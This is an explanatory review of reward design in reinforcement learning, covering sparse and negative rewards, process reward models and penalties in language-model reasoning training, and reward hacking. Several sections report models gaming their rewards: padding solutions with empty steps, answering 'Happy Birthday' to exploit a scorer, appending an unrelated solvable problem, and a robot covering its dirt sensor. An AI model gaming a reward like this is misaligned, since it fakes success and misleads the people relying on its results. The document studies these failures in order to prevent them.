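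The reward's sign did cause trouble at first. In another appendix, Bates and colleagues tried five versions of the clean-network reward, with shifts from +0.5 to -1.5, and initially found large differences between them. This happened because their PPO program clipped the gradients for the value estimate and the policy together, so the larger value errors after a shift shrank the policy updates.

With separate networks, separate limits and some further tuning, at least 24 of 25 runs reached the best score for every shift in networks with a fixed move order and no decoys. Scores still depended somewhat on the shift in the hardest setting, which had decoys and a random move order. The average score there was 2.69 without a shift and 4.98 with a shift of -1.5.

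The same problem may have weakened learning with the dense penalties, which produce large negative values when the defended network is large. Bates and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of dense and sparse rewards with separate limits, so the sparse rewards may have done better partly because of their scale. Scale could also help explain why the dense penalties did worse with DQN. DQN has no policy update for large values to weaken, but large targets can also slow a value network's learning. Bates and colleagues add that sparse rewards work well here partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network. An untrained defender can therefore earn the reward almost immediately, whereas an untrained arm has to find its target first.

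### Rewards of -1 and 0 in hindsight experience replay

In goal-conditioned learning, the agent receives a goal as an input, such as a position for a box, and has to reach it. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm with a reward of -1 until it reached the goal and 0 once it had. This reward became a common choice after that paper.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards with a task in which the agent has to turn a string of n bits into a target string by flipping one bit per step. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so an agent that starts by acting at random will practically never reach the target and see a reward other than -1. A bonus for novelty doesn't help, because there are too many strings to visit.

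Hindsight experience replay stores each episode a second time, replacing the original goal with one the agent reached. If a robot arm pushes a box to the wrong place, the second copy treats that place as the goal, so the step that got the box there earns 0 instead of -1. The agent can then learn from the difference in reward even though the original attempt failed. With this technique, DQN solved the bit-flipping task for up to 50 bits, compared with 13 without it.

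In three simulated tasks, the arm had to push, slide or lift an object. DDPG, a value-based method for continuous actions, failed completely without relabelling and succeeded almost perfectly with it, using the same -1 reward in both cases. When the reward was based on the object's distance from the goal, DDPG failed with and without relabelling. In some of these runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because pushing it the wrong way lowered the reward.

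In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on a wider set of arm and hand tasks, with five runs each. With relabelling, agents could now learn from distance rewards, but they did better with rewards of -1 and 0. Without relabelling, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from. Plappert and colleagues suggest that a sparse reward makes the value function simpler to learn, since the network only has to separate success from failure. A distance reward also favours moving straight towards the goal, even when the hand should first get a better grip.

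In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) compared two reward schemes on a simulated robot arm, using five runs and keeping all other settings equal. One gave -1 at each step before the goal was reached and 0 at the goal, and the other gave 0 and +1. They found that the -1 and 0 rewards were crucial for success. If learning continues after the goal is reached, adding 1 to every reward raises every value (expected discounted return) by 50 when the discount factor γ is 0.98. Zhang and Stadie argue that this offset eventually makes learning diverge.

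The values run from -50 to 0 under one reward and from 0 to 50 under the other, so the size of the offset can't be the whole explanation. Optimistic initial values may also contribute, since a network whose initial values are near 0 is optimistic only under the negative reward. In a third version, Zhang and Stadie fixed the value of reaching the goal at 1, which removes the offset, but this also did worse than rewards of -1 and 0. They attribute this to the agent having no reason to stay at the goal.

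The advantage of rewards of -1 and 0 largely disappeared in their other experiments, where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions. The success rates in the table varied by about 4 to 7 percentage points between runs.

| Task | Rewards 0 and +1 | Rewards -1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a place in four rooms | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Land a spacecraft at a given place | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Push a puck | 57.6% | 54.6% |
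| Open a door to a given angle | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| Turn a valve | 22.8% | 20.2% |

Only the landing task shows a sizeable difference. The sign of the reward can therefore determine whether a particular program learns at all, but this effect doesn't reliably occur with other tasks and programs.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, seem to offer stronger evidence for negative rewards. They added extra rewards at random steps while a robot arm learned to slide a puck. Extra penalties improved its success rate up to a point, and extra positive rewards reduced it. However, they trained on only one task with one random seed. They also left the relabelled rewards, which made up about 80% of the training data, at 0. With +1 added to every ordinary step, a failed attempt earned 0, the same as a relabelled success.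 This inconsistency may explain the poor results with positive rewards, and they expect that changing the relabelled reward to +1 would have helped.

### Does early experience predict success?

The sign of the reward may matter less than how often an untrained agent encounters informative differences in return. If so, the agent's early experience should also predict success in other tasks. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested this most broadly in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They used 155 tasks in which every action has a fixed result, drawn from Atari games, other video games and grid worlds. For each task, they calculated the exact value of taking each action and then acting at random. In 104 of the tasks, always choosing the action with the highest value was the best policy.

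PPO found the best policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). This tests both parts of the explanation together, because random behaviour has to produce differences in return and those differences have to favour the right actions. However, the result is a correlation across tasks, and the 24 failures and 15 unexpected successes show that other factors matter.

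A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure shows the same pattern in models trained to generate videos of solved puzzles. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), 1,000 training steps raised a model's success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the success rate rose from 2.4% to 2.5%. Other differences between the puzzles could also explain the gap, but a reward that gave partial credit provided useful feedback before full solutions became common.

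An agent can sometimes learn even if random behaviour never reaches the goal. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained a simulated arm to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins and insert a peg. A random policy had no successes in 600,000 episodes of each task. Their agent received no reward, only an example of the goal state. On average, it first succeeded after 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg.

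The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a network to predict which states are likely to follow an action, and the policy chooses actions that make the goal state more likely. Both successful and failed attempts provide data for these predictions. Liu and colleagues say they lack a clear theoretical understanding of why the method explores so well. Given their result, the rule of 10 hits in 20,000 steps applies only to agents that learn solely from the rewards they receive. A designer whose robot never reaches the goal by acting randomly can therefore keep the simple reward and change the learning method.

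## Penalties in training language models to reason

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the solution is an episode. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, each action adds more text, and the episode ends when the model ends its answer. As in the maze, the policy determines the length of the episode, so a reward or penalty on every step can change which answer is best.

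### A solution as a sequence of steps

Researchers can treat each token as an action, or group tokens into reasoning steps and treat each step as one action. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning steps. A program finds where each step ends, for example by looking for special markers or labels such as "Step 3". A robot's steps follow a clock, but a language model writes these labels itself, so it can split one calculation into five steps or put a whole solution into one without changing the mathematics.

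The simplest reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 (or -1) if it doesn't. Researchers call this training with verifiable rewards. A response truncated at the length limit usually contains no final answer, so it counts as a failure. Every token in the response normally receives the same credit, which amounts to γ = 1. With a lower γ, a negative reward would shrink as the response got longer, so training could favour longer wrong responses.

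The success reward is sparse, so if a solution goes wrong at the fifth of nine steps, all nine get the same credit. A process reward model is meant to fix this. It is a second model, trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect, that scores the latest step given the problem and the solution so far. The best-known collection of labelled steps, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels supplied by people.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled solution steps automatically. They cut each solution off after a given step and had a language model finish it eight times. If any attempt reached the right answer, they labelled the step correct.

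### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Gao and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added a score of at most 1 for each step. Ten steps that score 0.9 each therefore earn 9, more than the correct answer does. Because the scores are positive, they produce survival bias, in which the model gains by continuing to write.

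During training, the solutions grew longer and the number of steps rose sharply. The model added short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of one word or an emoji. In one solution, which had a return of 146.42, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, while empty steps near the end scored between 0.12 and 0.20. At 0.15 each, 34 empty steps add more to the return than a correct answer does.

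The way the labels were made probably contributed. If a solution is good so far, adding an empty step such as "Step done" counts as correct, because a model that continues from there can still reach the right answer. The label doesn't record whether the step brought the solution any closer.

### Two corrections to the step scores

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to stop the sum from growing. The first, which they call Clip, replaces each score r with

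min(r - η, 0)

where η is a threshold. Steps that score above η get 0 and all others get a penalty, so no step reward is positive. This reverses the zero-clipping used for walking robots, which removed negative totals to stop the robot from ending its episode early. Clip removes positive rewards to stop the model from prolonging its answer.

The other correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution of K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, the rewards are

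r₁ - r₂, r₂ - r₃, …, r_(K-2) - r_(K-1), r_(K-1), 0

The last step gets no step reward because the success reward already covers it. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the step rewards add up to the first step's score, r₁, however many steps follow. For example, a four-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gets Delta rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9.

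However, Delta is not potential-based shaping, because the remaining term depends on the first step the model writes and not only on the problem, so Delta can change which answer is best. The Delta rewards from step k onwards sum to r_k, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for the scores of later steps. This has the same effect as using γ = 0 for the step scores and γ = 1 for the success reward.

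The next table compares these rewards with a flat penalty of 0.5 per step. It shows how the total changes when the model adds a step in the middle of a solution, with η = 0.5.

| Step reward | Empty step scoring 0.15 | Repeated good step scoring 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | +0.15 | +0.95 |
| Score minus a flat penalty of 0.5 | -0.35 | +0.45 |
| Clip | -0.35 | 0 |
| Delta | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues trained the model with each reward for up to five epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Greedy decoding always picks the model's most probable next token, while sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

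| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success reward | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success reward and raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success reward and normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Success reward and normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Success reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
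| Success reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success reward, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training on raw step scores made the model far worse. Its accuracy was 11.16% in the first epoch and fell further afterwards. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Subtracting the average still leaves above-average steps with positive scores, which the model can keep collecting.

The two corrections prevented the damage but improved only slightly on the success reward alone. Clip by itself had slightly lower greedy accuracy than the success reward, while the combination gained 0.86 percentage points. Across six models of two sizes, the combination raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 points on five and lowered it by 0.4 points on the sixth. Sampling accuracy rose on all six by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

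### Flat penalties and the price of length

A flat penalty is the same as Clip except that it lacks the ceiling at zero that stops repetition. With a penalty c, a step that scores r adds r - c to the total, so the model gains by repeating any step that scores above c. To stop this, the designer would have to set c above the highest score a useless step can get, which is close to 1. Nearly every useful step would then also lower the total, and termination bias would favour the shortest answer.

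Gao and colleagues tested this on solutions they had padded by hand with empty steps at the end, a repeated step from the middle, or a repeated last sentence. With a length penalty, the padded solutions often had higher returns than the originals. They describe the penalty as constant, but their formula subtracts kc from the k-th step's score, so the penalty grows with the step's position. Padding eventually stops raising the return under that formula, but with c = 0.01, a step that scores 0.95 still adds to the total until the 95th step.

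Dividing each score by the number of steps didn't remove the problem either. The total is then the average score, which the model can raise by repeating its best step. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 averages 0.8, and seven more steps at 0.9 raise the average to 0.87.

These tests only compared returns. Gao and colleagues did not train a model with the length penalty, so the tests don't show how it would affect accuracy. A large enough penalty would probably lower accuracy. Suppose the only other reward is 5 for a correct answer, and ten steps of checking would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%. Checking adds 0.5 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05 per step. With a larger penalty, the best policy skips the check and makes more mistakes.

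*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that short answers can come at the expense of reasoning. The researchers trained several models only on the models' own correct answers, without an explicit length penalty, and the answers became steadily shorter. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, ended up guessing the final answer without any working, and its accuracy fell on most of the validation problems they tracked. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because this kind of training also makes a model's answers less varied.

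### Scoring a solution by its worst step

People who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step rather than by the sum of its scores, since one wrong step is enough to invalidate a proof. Cheng and colleagues argue that training should use the same rule, so their objective is the expected minimum of the step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its return, and later steps get 0.

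To avoid rewriting the training program, they multiply each score by a weight and then add the results as usual. The weight for step i is

exp(-r_i/T) / Σ exp(-r_j/T)

where the sum runs over all the steps. Low scores get high weights, and as the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The model spent three steps planning and six steps solving, and made its first mistake in the fifth step. The table shows the return from each step onwards, with γ = 1, T = 1 and no baseline. The training runs used T = 0.1.

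| Step | Score | Return with summed scores | Return with weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | +2.54 | -0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | +1.57 | -0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | +0.82 | -0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | -0.17 | -0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | -0.53 | -1.07 | -0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | -0.54 | -0.21 |
| 7 | -0.70 | -1.24 | -0.25 |
| 8 | -0.22 | -0.54 | -0.08 |
| 9 | -0.32 | -0.32 | -0.05 |

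With summed scores, the planning steps get large positive returns even though the solution fails, and the model learned to plan at length without solving anything. With weighted scores, every return is negative, as it would be if the model were penalised for the wrong answer, and the first mistake gets the lowest return. Using the minimum also removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

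When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five sets of problems was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule and no success reward, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly higher than the 48.3% with the success reward alone. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the success reward on one of the sets.

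Adding a success reward for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this mixed reward's lead over the other two methods comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. On the other four sets, all three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixed reward also did best on two other base models, by 2 to 3 points.

The minimum rule also has a weakness. When Cheng and colleagues used only the process reward model, the models always learned to exploit it eventually. In one run, the model began at step 270 to answer with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not reflect the fact that no solution followed. An answer with no mathematics contains no wrong step, so its lowest score is high. Including the success reward for a tenth of the problems prevented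 this.

Training could still fail. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, a few long, repetitive answers happened to contain the correct result, so the checker rewarded them. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

### How a baseline can become a step penalty

Subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the average update unchanged. In an early version of their method, Cheng and colleagues instead subtracted a baseline from the reward at every step. The baseline for each answer was the average reward per step in the other answers to the same problem. This shifts the reward at every step of an answer by the same amount, so an answer with n steps loses n times the baseline.

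Suppose the baseline is 0.15 and three answers each have a total reward of 0.6. Subtracting the baseline from each step's reward leaves a total of 0.45 for an answer with one step, 0.3 for one with two steps and -0.3 for one with six steps. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single, extremely long step. The process reward model, which is meant to score steps separately, then gave only one score per solution. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting an average return from each token's return, so the subtraction no longer adds up over the answer.

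Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues reported both kinds of failure in *ScalePRM* (2025). They trained a process reward model that writes an explanation before judging each step correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 solutions per problem and several reward formulas.

One formula combined the verdict with the share of steps judged correct:

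0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The model split simple operations into more and more steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with basic additions spread over several lines. With two wrong steps in each solution, the share of correct steps rises from 89% to 95%. This increases the reward by about 0.02, but the training program compares each solution with others for the same problem, so a small gain can determine which ones it reinforces when their verdicts agree. This reward formula led to the lowest accuracy of the four compared.

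Another formula gave each step +1/K if it was correct and -1/K if it was incorrect, where K is the number of steps. Without an additional step penalty, the model put each solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1, while each of ten correct steps earns only 0.1. But the ten steps also add up to 1, so dividing by K doesn't by itself favour fewer steps. The program also subtracted the average step reward across all 16 solutions from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, ten correct steps total 0 and a single correct step earns 0.9, before rescaling. The early version of Cheng and colleagues' baseline had the same fault.

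Rahman and colleagues based the reward on the verdict alone, which doesn't depend directly on the number of steps. Average accuracy on six sets of problems was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a success reward based on the true answers. They had to add strict format rules, because without them the model failed at the given problem, then appended an unrelated one it could solve and received the full reward. A formula that used the step judgements only to decide which steps to update did better still on three of the sets, with 44.0% compared with 41.1%, but without a step penalty it too led to ever longer solutions.

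### Negative rewards and negative advantages

As at the fork in the maze, what matters to the update is an answer's advantage, not the sign of its reward. Many programs for training language models use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and computes

advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With rewards of +1 and -1, the mean is -0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones -0.58. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages, so penalising wrong answers instead of giving them zero has no effect here.

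If all eight answers are wrong and each gets -1, the mean is also -1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often when problems are hard. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight answers wrong 66% of the time.

A length penalty is meant as a minor correction, but on the hardest problems, where every answer is wrong, it is the only thing the model learns from. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and a small length penalty makes their rewards -1.01, -1.02, -1.03 and -1.04. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, -0.45 and -1.34. The shortest wrong answer is then reinforced as strongly as a correct answer would be in a group containing both correct and wrong answers.

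Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model only on its wrong answers, giving each a reward of -1. Normalisation would have set every advantage to zero, so they turned it off and used the reward directly as the advantage.

### Where the probability goes

A model that is only pushed away from wrong answers can still become more accurate because its probabilities must add up to 1. The numbers that a language model's softmax turns into token probabilities are called logits. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified loss in which a sampled token y has probability π_y and the answer is wrong. The update changes the logits in proportion to

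-π_y(1 - π_y) for the sampled token

+π_y π_v for every other token v

The table applies this to a made-up example in which the correct next token is "7" but the model samples "6". The step size is 1.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" (sampled, wrong) | 0.60 | -0.24 | 0.50 |
| "7" (correct) | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| "2" | 0.09 | +0.054 | 0.10 |
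| an irrelevant word | 0.01 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

The correct token, "7", gains most because the model's earlier training had already made it the most probable alternative. The update contains no information about which alternative is right. If the model had given "2" a higher probability than "7", "2" would have gained more.

Because of the factor 1 - π_y, the penalty barely changes tokens the model is nearly certain of. Many of the tokens in a wrong solution are ordinary words or correct grammar, and penalising a token with a probability of 0.99 changes its logit by only about -0.01. Updates also stop on problems the model no longer gets wrong. By contrast, an entropy bonus makes the model's most confident choices less likely even when they are right, and raises other tokens simply because they are improbable.

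When the model samples a correct answer and gets +1, all the signs reverse. The sampled token gains and every alternative loses, including other correct ways to continue. Repeated updates of this kind concentrate probability on a few solutions.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, sampling eight answers per problem. One version learned only from wrong answers and another only from correct ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution at all within 256 attempts.

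| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

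Training that never reinforced a correct answer raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the results of standard methods. It also kept the original model's ability to solve nearly every problem when given 256 attempts, whereas training on correct answers reduced that ability. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because the competition has 30 problems, so scores of 53.3% and 46.7% are two problems apart.

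The contrast was larger in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with the long reasoning turned off. Training on wrong answers brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with the long reasoning turned on, while training on correct answers lowered its accuracy.

The method depends on the model already having good alternatives, and most of the tests used Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Performance also declined when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of updates. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight, which avoided this decline.

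Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models for 300 training steps and got less favourable results. Training on either right or wrong answers alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training on both worked better. Either kind alone harmed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress when trained on wrong answers and began to write garbled text.

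The garbled text results from the update rule. Each penalty moves probability from the sampled token to the others. If the next most probable token is also wrong, training penalises it too once the model samples it, and the probability spreads to less and less plausible tokens. Without correct answers to raise the probability of good tokens, this stops only if the model gets the problem right. The length of training may also explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues saw a decline after hundreds of updates. Tang and colleagues' batch settings imply 16 updates per training step, or about 4,800 in all.

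Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of correct and wrong answers when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training depended on the ratio of the weights and hardly at all on their absolute values. The model did best on new problems when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Weighting wrong answers more heavily kept the model's answers varied but slowed its progress. It also widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the training program and by the separate program that generates the answers, which can make training unstable.

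They then scaled the updates for individual tokens. They initially doubled the advantage for improbable tokens in correct answers and probable tokens in wrong answers, then gradually reduced the extra weight during training. This raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five sets of problems from 44.1 to 48.7, compared with 45.3 when all wrong answers had more weight. Both correct and wrong answers were still necessary.

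### When a check can only prove an answer wrong

Training only on wrong answers is more attractive when right answers can't be confirmed. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes a few tests may still have a bug they don't catch. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong on the CodeContests problem set and 65% on TACO. A reward for passing would reinforce these faulty programs along with the correct ones.

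Their method therefore never raises the probability of a passing answer directly. For each failed answer, it compares the current probability with the probability under a fixed reference model, using the loss

(2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ))

where Δ is the difference between the two log-probabilities and β sets how sharply the penalty fades. The strength of the push is 2/(1 + exp(-βΔ)). With β = 1, this is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.1 once the answer has become 20 times less probable than under the reference model. The model thus stops moving away from mistakes it has already made rare.

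The method also multiplies the penalty on each failed answer by the share of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the other 12 each get a quarter of the full penalty. If none pass, the penalty is zero, because the failures don't show which answers should become more likely. Problems that no answer solves therefore give no training signal, as with GRPO, but here this is deliberate. The total penalty is greatest when half of the answers pass.

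Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on code, logic and mathematics problems. Their method raised the smaller model's average pass@16 on five sets of problems from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 50.7% for Zhu and colleagues' weighted method. After training on CodeContests, the model averaged 29.5% on three other sets of code problems, while the model trained with GRPO averaged 23.3%, no better than the original model.

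The method's advantage depends on the number of attempts. These are the results of the smaller model on CodeContests.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted method of Zhu and colleagues | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Negative-only method | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO is much better with one attempt, even though its rewards include false passes. The negative-only model solves far more problems with 512 attempts, but a user needs some way to find the correct program among them. The public tests can eliminate many of the failures but can't confirm that a passing program is correct.

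A check that misses most errors also leaves the method with little to learn from. Xu and colleagues had a language model look for mistakes in answers to a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The model was nearly always right when it rejected an answer, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. GRPO outperformed the method only on this set, scoring 77.0% against 76.5% on the larger model.

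## When agents optimise the proxy instead of the goal

Xu and colleagues' language models wrote many faulty programs that passed the public tests. Passing the tests is a proxy reward, which the designer uses because a training program can compute it, while no program can compute whether the code is correct, which is the actual goal. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while doing worse on the intended goal. Examples include the bicycle that rode in circles and the language models that padded their solutions with empty steps.

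### A robot that covers its dirt sensor

Suppose a cleaning robot receives -1 per step until its sensor reports no dirt, which ends the episode. The room has 20 dirty patches and the robot can clean one per step. It can also cover the sensor, which takes three steps. Without discounting, cleaning has a return of -20 and covering has a return of -3, so covering the sensor is the best policy.

The exit and the pit in the maze had the same two returns, but the designer could add a penalty for the pit because the program could detect which ending the agent had reached. Here the sensor detects no dirt in either case, so any reward or penalty for ending the episode applies to both.

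Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it preserves whichever policy is best under the original reward, even if that policy is wrong. If the potential is minus the number of dirty patches the sensor reports, shaping adds 20 to both returns, as it did in the maze, and covering is still better by 17. Shaping could also make the shortcut easier to learn, because the reported dirt drops from 20 patches to none on the shortcut's last step, so that step now gives +19.

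Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't help either. Cleaning gives the robot more total reward than covering its sensor only once every step's reward is positive, and the robot then maximises its reward by never finishing. The designer has to measure something else, such as whether the sensor is covered, or build the robot so that it can't reach the sensor.

### When two rewards can come apart

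Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward, which represents what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π' such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π')

A proxy reward is hackable if there are two policies, π and π', such that switching from π to π' raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Neither policy has to be optimal under the proxy, because training often stops at a suboptimal one.

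In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy and true rewards are hackable. Cleaning only the attic gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and true rewards never rank two combinations in opposite orders.

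Letting the robot choose at random makes it possible to raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If it instead cleans only the attic with probability 0.6, and otherwise cleans nothing, its expected return is 0.6 under both rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are hackable in every task unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return. The proof is simplest for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they share a best policy and a worst policy. A robot can choose randomly between these two policies, and changing the probability of each can give it any expected return in between.

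Suppose a third policy has the same proxy return as a robot that follows the best policy 70% of the time, but the same true return as one that follows it 30% of the time. A robot that follows the best policy 50% of the time then has a lower proxy return than the third policy but a higher true return, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, the two percentages must therefore match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

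Because potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies, a shaped proxy is hackable in exactly the same cases as the unshaped one.

The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain a continuous range of policies. It fails for finite sets, such as the deterministic policies of a finite task, where every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. However, this result only shows that a safe proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be safe. For example, cleaning and covering the sensor are both deterministic policies, so the designer would have to exclude covering the sensor specifically.

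Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that training may never reach. They note that a dishwashing robot's reward can safely ignore climate change, since the robot is very unlikely to solve it during training. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who found reward hacking in five of nine settings with deliberately flawed proxies. In some experiments, the true return first rises with the proxy and then suddenly collapses, so good early results don't show that a proxy is safe.

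### Keeping a policy close to known behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

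In one task, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the goal is to reduce commuting times. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because people arrive sooner when traffic moves faster. But the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation between average speed and commuting times did not reveal this problem.

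Their remedy is to penalise the policy for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under the base policy. They measure the difference between the two policies with the chi-squared divergence, χ². For each state and action, it divides the optimised policy's frequency by the base policy's frequency, averages this ratio over the optimised policy's own behaviour, and subtracts 1. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, they prove that

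true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain - √((1 - r²)χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1.44 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.35. But χ² is at least 99 for a policy that spends all its time in situations that make up 1% of the base policy's behaviour. At the same r, even a proxy gain of 5 then does not guarantee a true gain, because the term subtracted from it is at least about 6.

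The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty common in training language models compares only the action probabilities of the trained policy and the base policy, so it can miss changes that build up over time. In a simulated diabetes task, the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step keeps its action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states visited detects this change.

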